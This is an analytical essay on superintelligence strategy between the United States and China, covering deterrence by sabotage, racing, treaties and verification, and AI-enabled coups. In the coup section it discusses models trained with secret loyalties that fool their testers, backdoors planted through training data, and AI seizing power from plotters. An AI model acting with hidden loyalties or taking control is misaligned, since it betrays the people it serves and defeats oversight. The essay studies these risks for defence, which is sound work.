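In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways detection could fail. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, conclude that it was racing to superintelligence and set off an unnecessary attack. Or they might miss a new model architecture and do nothing while China pulled ahead.

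Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but improvements in algorithms are harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model built for much less than American companies were spending. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Arnold adds that spies who monitor a laboratory's progress can steal its methods, so the target can't tell whether they are there to keep the peace or to catch up.

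Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They think rivals would misread each other even without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage would give both sides a reason to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government needs a credible threat to obtain inspections, but without inspections it can't see violations and so can't credibly threaten to punish them. As a way out, he considers threatening something unrelated to the suspected project, which is closer to blackmail.

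The reply only partly succeeds. Misjudgements would happen anyway, but they do more damage when governments have a policy of attacking on suspicion. The unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI have also made the problem harder since 2025.

### Where the line is

Hendrycks has proposed treating thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as a red line. Wildeford and Delaney expect a country to approach any such line in steps too small to justify an attack. Recent experience supports them. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, while people still direct the research. If the human role shrinks a little each month, no single month's change will seem to justify an attack.

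Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Governments could gradually clarify what they will tolerate through talks or, if talks fail, small acts of sabotage.

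Vague threats sometimes work, but everyone recognises an attack on a power grid as hostile, whereas ordinary companies do AI research to improve their products. An American laboratory could come close to China's line without its own government noticing. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating enough compute to train a frontier model, both of which inspectors could see. This would mean giving up many benefits of AI along with the danger, and the result would look more like an enforced ban than a standoff between two AI powers.

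### Scattered and buried data centres

A developer could protect its training from attack by spreading it over many sites or putting its computers underground. It could also repair the damage. Abecassis notes that developers watch training closely and can return to a version of the model saved before the sabotage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed both countries but never stopped either. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

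According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a large data centre would take three to five times as long to build underground, and the total cost would rise to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be harder still. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction, and a bunker would not protect against hackers or disloyal employees.

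Sabotage may be useful even if it only delays a project. American companies are perhaps 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so China could protect itself for a while by delaying them that long. The United States would presumably sabotage Chinese projects in return, and the gap might reopen. MAIM could then produce a slower race with constant low-level attacks, which is roughly what happened in the war games.

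Better defences could also make things worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the threat of missile strikes would be the only deterrent left. A government would then have to choose between accepting a rival's monopoly and risking a war.

### An explosion too fast to stop

MAIM depends on an intelligence explosion that is neither too fast nor too slow. If AI went from automating research to superintelligence in days, a rival would learn of it too late to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, which would leave plenty of time. But if the transition took many years, the leader might never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone, and rivals would have little reason to attack.

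Mazarr expects superintelligence to come slowly, through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. He thinks discoveries will take years to turn into weapons or products. He therefore doubts the size of the avoided loss in the sabotage condition. His view would remove much of the case for both MAIM and a decisive American lead.

Beliefs about how fast AI will advance could be dangerous even if they are wrong, because a government that fears a sudden leap has reason to act before it gets better intelligence. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack as superintelligence gets close, and so tries to attack first.

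### The risk of war

Rehman and his colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity. The threat of retaliation might also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy of 2018, which allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

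Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for dominance as aggression and sabotaging it as self-defence. They also argue that refusing to plan for sabotage would not make governments less tempted by it. If states knew the steps of escalation in advance, a crisis could at least begin with a warning rather than a missile strike.

Experts disagree widely about whether a government would go that far. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of the AI industry's hype about military AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think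 a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as proposed, and about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how someone can take MAIM seriously as a prediction and still be frightened of relying on it.

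### Reassurance and resilience instead

Several proposals from 2026 try to make sabotage less tempting. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps up with the other and protects its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand whatever the transition to AGI brings, without trying to win the race or slow it. Both proposals favour hardened data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to do without.

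*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could show it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Such a promise, like the one in Aschenbrenner's deal, would be hard to enforce against a much stronger United States, and a later president might not share the intentions of the president who made it. But China may doubt that superintelligence would bring total dominance, or that the United States will get it first, and then a moderately convincing promise could be enough to prevent an attack.

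These proposals address the fear of conquest better than the fear of an accident. If China believed that an American laboratory was about to lose control of a superintelligence, a promise to respect Chinese sovereignty would not reassure it.

### What remains of an American monopoly

If the argument for MAIM is right, the United States can't monopolise superintelligence even with perfect security. Aschenbrenner's precautions would keep Chinese spies from copying a model, but they would not stop a missile or protect the power grid. Perfect secrecy might even provoke an attack, because the Chinese government would have to guess how dangerous the project was.

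The two strategies therefore call for different levels of laboratory security. Aschenbrenner wants laboratories to be able to keep out the most capable states. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend security that could stop well-funded terrorists, and leave the higher standard to those who want tighter control. As Delaney explains, anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not aim for the highest level of security, because rivals need to be able to see what laboratories are doing and to have milder options than bombing. On this view, even the theft of model weights can help, because it narrows the American lead that China fears. But a laboratory open to Chinese spies may also be open to North Korean ones, and everyone in this debate wants to keep superintelligence away from North Korea.

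The United States could refuse to accept the standoff. Wildeford and Delaney describe a policy of hiding and fortifying AI projects and promising massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. Hiding and fortifying the projects would make sabotage less likely to succeed, and the threat of retaliation would make it more dangerous to attempt. As of July 2026, the United States had no clear declared strategy of this kind, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) said it still needed one.

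Hendrycks and his colleagues don't expect the standoff to last. They hope that growing wealth and better inspections will eventually let the powers develop superintelligence together, slowly and under joint supervision. Until then, MAIM would protect countries from one another by keeping any of them from getting too far ahead. It would do much less to protect people inside China, whose government would keep its own advanced AI and could use it against them.

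## The case for not building superintelligence until there is an agreement

A third group thinks no country should build superintelligence until governments have agreed on terms. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. 64 percent of Americans polled by the institute thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable.

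Many supporters of a ban fear losing control of AI. But some of their arguments imply that a race would create the dangers it is meant to prevent, so they also matter to people who worry mainly about China.

### How talk of a race can start one

Political scientists use the word "securitisation" for the process in which someone with authority declares that an issue threatens a nation's existence, the public or the government accepts this, and extraordinary measures become acceptable. The number of deaths doesn't determine which issues are securitised. Nobody would expect a country to bomb a power station across the border because its pollution killed ten people a year, but the country might well bomb a launch site there after a missile killed five.

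In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Nathan Sears studied how the great powers had responded to threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate change. He found that they tended to fail when they treated the problem as a contest between nations rather than a danger they shared. Governments did better with the ozone hole, for example, than with nuclear weapons. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the plan failed and a nuclear arms race followed.

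Critics of *Situational Awareness* accuse Aschenbrenner of encouraging the same kind of failure. He presents the race as a fact, but a race on the scale he describes would be so expensive that governments might join it only if someone convinced them that national survival was at stake. A government that believed this would find it hard to follow his advice to slow down and use part of its lead to work on safety. Governments can also keep racing without a rival. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the Nazi bomb project had failed.

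Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, likewise warns that if the United States and China each see the other's AI advances as a loss for themselves, cooperation on safety will become hardest when they most need it. China is behind in AI, so a Chinese institution has an obvious reason to want the United States to compete less hard.

The critics have identified a real danger, but they haven't shown that China would hold back if Americans talked differently. American companies are also racing one another for commercial reasons. Governments may have agreed on the ozone hole mainly because it was cheap to fix, rather than because of how people described it.

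### Why winning might not help

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two beliefs behind the case for racing. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these beliefs, but argue that anyone who holds them should expect a race to bring three dangers, one after another.

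1. **War.** A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack its rival's data centres or chip factories while it still can. The United States could avoid this if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then it would have nobody to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but the construction and the demand for electricity would probably give it away. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.
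2. **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it. A decisive advantage would probably require a very sudden jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. A sudden jump would also leave the least time to work out how to control the new system.
3. **Concentration of power.** Even if the United States avoided war and kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that their country had over China. A race would make this worse, because the project would have to be quick and secret.

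A country benefits from winning only if it survives all three dangers. If it had an 80 percent chance of surviving each one, a figure invented for illustration, its chance of surviving all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

Katzke and Futerman also think Chinese spying leaves the United States with no good option, because China can keep up if its spies can get into the project and has more reason to use force if they can't. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

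This argument is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who holds both of its starting beliefs. It is a weaker reply to Anthropic, which doubts that the country with the best model automatically wins. Katzke and Futerman do not object to a country seeking a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But the same American laboratories now sell commercial AI and use AI to speed up AI research, so a rival may find it hard to tell whether the United States is seeking a general advantage or racing to superintelligence.

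### Whether China is in the race

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a new Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches people in all areas. In April 2026 the same commission heard testimony that China was pursuing a different goal. According to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), American companies want the most capable AI at any cost, while China is trying to reach as many users as possible with cheap models that are good enough for many purposes. Even large American companies use Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers.

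Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University, warned the commission not to assume that Chinese leaders share the American fixation on frontier AI. His best evidence is that the Chinese government apparently preferred supporting its own chipmakers to buying American chips, even if that meant shortages. The United States loosened its export controls in late 2025, but in April the commerce secretary told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world would presumably have bought every chip it could. Yet Chinese companies were smuggling in American chips worth billions of dollars, so they may want frontier AI more than their government does.

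Some Chinese writing fits Lohn's account. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng considers China's AI industry more resilient than America's. His subtitle, "Encircling the Cities From the Countryside", is Mao Zedong's phrase for winning the rural areas before attacking the towns.

There is also evidence that China is in the race for superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach it, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Tsinghua CISS notes that Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), have begun to discuss human-level AI in public. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese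 companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article didn't call for a slowdown, and it may not signal a change of policy. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar warnings from Chinese experts, who may influence policy but don't decide it. One of them, Yi Zeng, said on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

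The evidence suggests that Chinese companies are moving towards self-improving AI but that their government has not clearly made superintelligence a national goal. If that is right, an American crash programme meant to win a race with China might start one. But an agreement would still have to restrain Chinese companies.

### When racing pays

Suppose a country's rival is holding back. Let p be the chance that the country loses control of superintelligence if it races. Let W be the value of winning, D the damage from losing control and H the value of holding back. Racing is better than holding back if

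(1 − p)W − pD > H

With invented values of 100 for W, 200 for D and 40 for H, the condition becomes 100 − 300p > 40, so racing is the better choice only if p is below 20 percent.

The answer changes if the rival is already racing. If the country holds back, the rival will either lose control, in which case both lose 200, or win, in which case the country loses, say, 100. If the country races too and has an even chance of winning, the possible gain of 100 and the possible loss of 100 cancel out, leaving only the risk of losing control. The table shows the country's expected results if p is 30 percent whoever builds the system.

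| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 40 | −130 |
| **Country races** | 10 | −60 |

The country should hold back if its rival does, and race if its rival races. Against a racing rival, racing is better whenever the chance of losing control, p, is below 100 percent, because holding back would not protect the country from its rival's accident. Holding back could become the better choice if a contest between two countries were much more dangerous than one country racing alone. In this example, the contest would have to raise the chance of losing control from 30 percent to more than 65 percent.

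Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it believes the other will show restraint too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

They also give an example in which a rational government races. American leaders in the example believe there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if the United States builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If these leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, they will choose the 10 percent risk. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5 percent would reverse their decision.

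The more dangerous a country thinks racing is, the less it needs to trust its rival before holding back. With the numbers in the table, it should hold back only if it is at least 70 percent sure that its rival will too. If p were 50 percent, it would need to be only about 36 percent sure. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on compliance could work even if they were far from perfect. That is true if leaders are frightened enough of losing control. If they put p below 20 percent, even perfect checks would not persuade them to hold back.

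*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model. Based on surveys of experts, it assumes that a country that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and that one that pauses has none. Suppose two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and there is little technological uncertainty. In this model, a joint pause is then stable if both governments think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A country would pause while its rival raced only if it thought a catastrophe would be about 8.9 times as bad.

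If the leading country has a 73 percent chance of winning, its threshold for joining a pause falls from 1.6 to about 0.4, while its rival's rises to about 2.8. A longer American lead could therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing. That would be a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and negotiate afterwards, and for Anthropic's belief that talks go best when the United States is far ahead.

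The model probably makes pausing look too attractive. In it, countries that pause can still win, just as if they had carried on more carefully, so it describes a safer race better than an indefinite ban. It also assumes each country decides only once, whereas real governments would keep reconsidering. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants the ban.

### Breaking out of a treaty

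Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a treaty "fanciful". He thinks that governments worried enough about AI to sign one would also realise that being a few months behind could leave them behind for good. Each would be tempted to break the treaty by secretly starting an intelligence explosion, and would fear that the others were about to do the same.

Aschenbrenner compares a ban on superintelligence with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large reductions, but each kept thousands of warheads. The agreement was stable because if one had cheated and built more, the other could still have destroyed it. A world with no nuclear weapons would be unstable, because the first country to build a few could threaten everyone else. He thinks a ban would be unstable in the same way, because a short crash programme could give a country that cheated an enormous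 advantage. He adds that arms limits between the world wars, such as the Washington Naval Treaty, made things less stable because technology was changing so quickly.

Katzke and Futerman would reply that a government has much less reason to cheat if it is likely to lose control of the superintelligence it builds, which, unlike a bomb, could act on its own. On their view, a rational government would break the treaty only if it thought its rival was already doing so. But a government confident of keeping control would still have good reason to cheat. The treaty therefore depends on both governments believing that racing is very dangerous, and each knowing that the other believes it too.

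Timing also matters. A treaty can survive an attempt to cheat if

time to detect + time to respond < time to break out

Suppose inspectors need two months to notice a violation and governments need another six to stop it. The treaty is then safe only if a violator would need more than eight months to build superintelligence. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used the same principle, aiming to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

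Better algorithms let a cheat do more with the same chips, which shortens the time needed to break out. A treaty that stopped large training runs but allowed research to continue would therefore become less safe each year, which is an argument for signing early. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so a treaty signed now would not require either side to give it up. By contrast, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 partly because the United States already had the bomb.

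### What inspectors could see

Arms control is rare because inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating without learning enough to threaten the country they inspect, according to research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that Katzke and Futerman draw on. This is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and isn't something the economy depends on. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence might meet both, because a project to build it would need exceptionally large data centres and no economy depends on it yet.

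Satellites could spot the data centres. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into chips could provide further checks. Countries could also keep their training chips separate from those that run military AI, so that inspectors wouldn't learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman would leave drones, hacking tools and AI that can design biological weapons to separate agreements. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train a frontier model, so that inspectors could count chips.

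Counting chips would work less well if developers could spread training over many small sites or needed fewer chips, as Katzke and Futerman admit. It also reveals little about what the chips are doing. In a data centre that serves millions of customers, AI that is improving AI may look much like any other work. During Anthropic's delay, for example, inspectors could have confirmed that the company wasn't pretraining a new model. But its other research continued, which is why Lifland expected the delay to achieve little. An effective treaty would have to limit that research too, and this would require much more intrusive inspections.

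Governments could develop the tools to verify a treaty before deciding whether they want one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy under which the United States would keep its options open, partly by building this technology. Building it would cost little compared with the race, and without it, a government that later wanted a treaty might be unable to check whether its rival complied.

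Someone would also have to enforce the treaty. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of such a conflict might be enough to make countries comply. A treaty could thus rely on the same threat as deterrence by sabotage, but the countries would at least have agreed beforehand on what counted as a violation.

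### Stopping until laboratories are secure

One proposal requires no agreement with China. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, accepts that the United States needs a lead but argues that its labs should stop developing more capable AI until they can resist state hackers. Cybersecurity startups have broken into labs within hours, so a hostile government could probably steal an AI capable of automating research. The United States would then lose its lead just when it needed that time to work on safety.

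The risk of theft weakens the case for racing. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a rival steals the system and cancels the benefit of winning. W then falls from 100 to 50, and the condition for racing against a restrained rival becomes 50 − 250p > 40. Racing is then the better choice only if the chance of losing control is below 4 percent, rather than 20 percent.

One objection is that Chinese laboratories would keep working. If they are half a year behind and American laboratories need longer than that to become secure, the United States could lose its lead by stopping rather than through theft. The proposal makes most sense if security can improve quickly, or if China's progress depends heavily on American breakthroughs. Lohn suggests a milder form of pressure, in which Congress would demand assurances that AI companies can protect their technology before giving them help with energy,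 finance or lighter regulation.

### Where the politics stands

In September 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI, Reason magazine reported in November. Congress has not passed it. Casar has since said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. A ban in the United States alone would work well if China also held back, but would leave the United States with the worst result in the table if China raced.

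The British government is asking for less, and none of its aims would forbid anyone to build superintelligence. On November 30, 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that Britain hopes to secure while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

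Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Even so, Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

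The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After President Trump visited China in May, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two governments would start a dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

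Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump spoke the next day of "joint guardrails", but he had just dismissed the idea of worldwide rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither leader has announced a limit on AI capabilities or offered to let the other country's inspectors into his own country's data centres.

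## The risk that Americans themselves misuse superintelligence

A lead, a standoff and a treaty are meant to restrain foreign governments. A fourth group of researchers worries about the Americans who would control a superintelligence built in the United States. If a president, a general or a company head could use it to take power, keeping it from foreign dictators would not protect American democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, describes how such a takeover could happen.

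### How a few people could take power

A coup needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to carry out the new ruler's orders, and it fails if enough of them refuse. Davidson and colleagues think that AI more capable than people in every area would weaken this protection in three ways.

One risk is that a head of state could gradually replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Each step might look like ordinary modernisation, especially if China was automating its own forces. But once machines did most of the fighting and administration, few people would be left who could refuse an illegal order, and an elected president could ignore a court ruling or a lost election.

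Another risk is secret loyalty. The head of a laboratory could have a model trained to serve one person while behaving normally for everyone else, including the people who test it. The armed forces might then install it in their robots. Once AI does most AI research, a secretly loyal model could also pass the loyalty on to the models it helps build. Control of part of the army could be enough for a coup, since a few battalions have sometimes succeeded when other units stayed out of the way.

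The last is exclusive access. The head of a laboratory with the best model could set millions of copies of it to planning, hacking, designing weapons or writing propaganda. Today anyone who wanted that much expert help would have to recruit thousands of people, some of whom would refuse or talk to a journalist.

Some of these routes are easier to notice than others. Replacing an army with robots would take years and Congress would have to pay for it, but a secret loyalty might leave no trace. A former Mossad cyber operative told the consultancy Gladstone AI that the worst outcome would be an American AI weapon containing a Chinese or Russian backdoor, which a spy could plant by tampering with the training data. An insider would have much easier access to that data than a spy.

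A reader who commented on the online version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that a coup carried out with AI could end with the AI in charge. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the power they seized, and they would no longer have enough human helpers to keep it in check. That risk ought to discourage plotters, though people willing to overthrow a government may not be careful enough to heed it.

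### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues want laboratories to forbid their AI systems from helping anyone, including the laboratories' own executives, stage a coup. They also want outside experts to audit models and their training for secret loyalties, and laboratories to share their strongest systems with several independent groups so that no group has abilities that nobody else can match.

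They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI. Military systems should follow the law, and no one person should be able to direct enough of them to stage a coup. Congress should have experts who understand what the laboratories are building. The government should buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers and avoid merging the laboratories into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

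Using several suppliers makes it less likely that the whole force is compromised, but more likely that some part of it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each supplier independently has a 10 percent chance of hiding a secret loyalty in its systems. With one supplier, the chance that the whole force is compromised is 10 percent. With three, that chance falls to 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one supplier's systems are compromised rises to about 27 percent. If a few units are enough for a coup, the benefit of using several suppliers depends on whether the other suppliers' systems would resist.

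A leader who was already close to taking power could also remove the safeguards. The authors reply that no leader could remove all of them alone, and that leaders who never see an opportunity may never form the intention. They also think the rules are easier to agree on now, while nobody knows who would benefit from breaking them.

### Who would command a government project

Aschenbrenner also fears what company heads could do with superintelligence, and he concludes that the government should take over. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he calls it "quite plausible" that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. The executive would not need the company's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. He expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily,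 and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. The government's relationship with the companies might resemble the one it has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

Little of this has happened. Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that by May 2026 the laboratories had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars for AI. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines are still to come.

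Aschenbrenner trusts the government more than the companies because the constitution, the courts and the habits of public servants have restrained it for hundreds of years. He argues that the armed forces could already seize power, and Americans don't guard against that by letting companies own nuclear weapons. He writes that the companies' own governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.

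But one of the restraints he lists is that generals refuse illegal orders, and automated armed forces might not need those generals. The nuclear comparison is also weak because a president could use superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, to run the civil service, read everyone's messages or win an argument.

He does suggest some new checks. He thinks Congress should know about the project and the Senate should confirm its main officials. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, was kept secret even from the vice president. He also expects allied democracies to have some restraining influence. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out what a sensible chain of command would look like.

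*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a Gladstone AI report based on interviews with laboratory researchers and security officials, warned that a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. Gladstone also consulted nuclear weapons specialists, who pointed out that the president doesn't make every nuclear decision. In some circumstances base commanders may launch, subject to further checks. An AI project could likewise decide in advance which urgent choices its operators may make and which must go to someone who answers to voters. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently.

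An officer in charge of a nuclear missile can choose little more than where to aim and whether to fire, but a person with a superintelligence can ask it for almost anything. The project would therefore need a way to check the instructions people give the superintelligence. If a model became persuasive enough to manipulate its operators, nobody should be allowed to use it alone. Gladstone AI also wants the overseers to talk directly to researchers, because dozens of people told it that laboratories filter the information that reaches the government.

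Most of the specialists Gladstone AI interviewed doubted that the government could run a superintelligence project from day to day. Gladstone AI suggests that companies do the technical work, probably under the Department of Energy, while the government supervises security, control of the AI and the chain of command. That would divide authority between people who understand the system and people who can give lawful orders. This division would work less well if the two sides had the same interests.

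### How secrecy weakens oversight

Letting only a few people enter the building or see the model gives foreign spies fewer people to recruit, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice a crime. Aschenbrenner expects the government to vet researchers thoroughly, monitor them constantly and restrict their freedom to leave. A project leader with those powers could also use them against whistleblowers, for example by taking away their security clearances.

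Automation would shrink the group further. One researcher told Gladstone AI that a single executive might eventually be the only person inside OpenAI's most secret project.

The conflict is only partial, because spies and overseers want partly different information. A foreign state wants the weights and the training methods, while a congressional committee needs to know who can instruct the system, what they have asked it to do and whether anyone has changed its rules. The committee could learn this from records, without having a copy of the model. Some precautions, such as ensuring that no one person can copy or retrain the model, hinder both spies and disloyal executives.

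Information about the model's capabilities is harder to share safely. Anthropic and OpenAI sensibly kept the details of their cryptography findings from the public, but this left most Americans relying on the companies and a few officials to decide how to use those findings.

Gladstone AI argues that visible democratic oversight would help the United States against China by giving other countries a reason to take the American side. It also thinks a superintelligence under Xi Jinping would be the worst case for anyone who fears concentrated power, because nothing would check him. This is a good reason to prefer an American project to a Chinese one, as long as the American checks still work once the project succeeds.

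### Competing laboratories and rules for the models

If several laboratories have similar systems, a company head who tried to take power would face rivals with comparable AI. But thieves would also have more laboratories to steal from, and the companies would find it harder to slow down together.

Competition also makes it easier for a government to find a company that will do what others refuse. Suppose five companies each have an 80 percent chance, again an invented figure, of rejecting an abusive request. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is only about 33 percent. Having several laboratories therefore protects better against an ambitious executive than against a president, because the president needs only one of them to agree.

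Published rules for model behaviour could require AI systems to refuse illegitimate orders. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. An army of AI systems that followed this rule would keep some of the protection that human soldiers now provide. Publishing the rules also lets outsiders test whether a model follows them.

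A company or government with the weights could still train a version with different rules, and the constitution does not fully cover some of Anthropic's specialised models. Another objection is that if an AI refuses an elected government's order because of rules a company wrote, the company has gained a power that nobody voted to give it. In 2026 the US government made much the same complaint about Anthropic's contracts.

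### The dispute over military uses of Claude

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive hacking. They prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without human supervision.

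That autumn the department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, he thought a promise to obey the law was not enough, because AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic's position in a court brief that described how much data the department and other agencies collect (ACLU and CDT 2026).

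According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Pentagon officials reportedly became concerned when Anthropic asked how they were using Claude, because they thought the company might try to limit uses it disliked.

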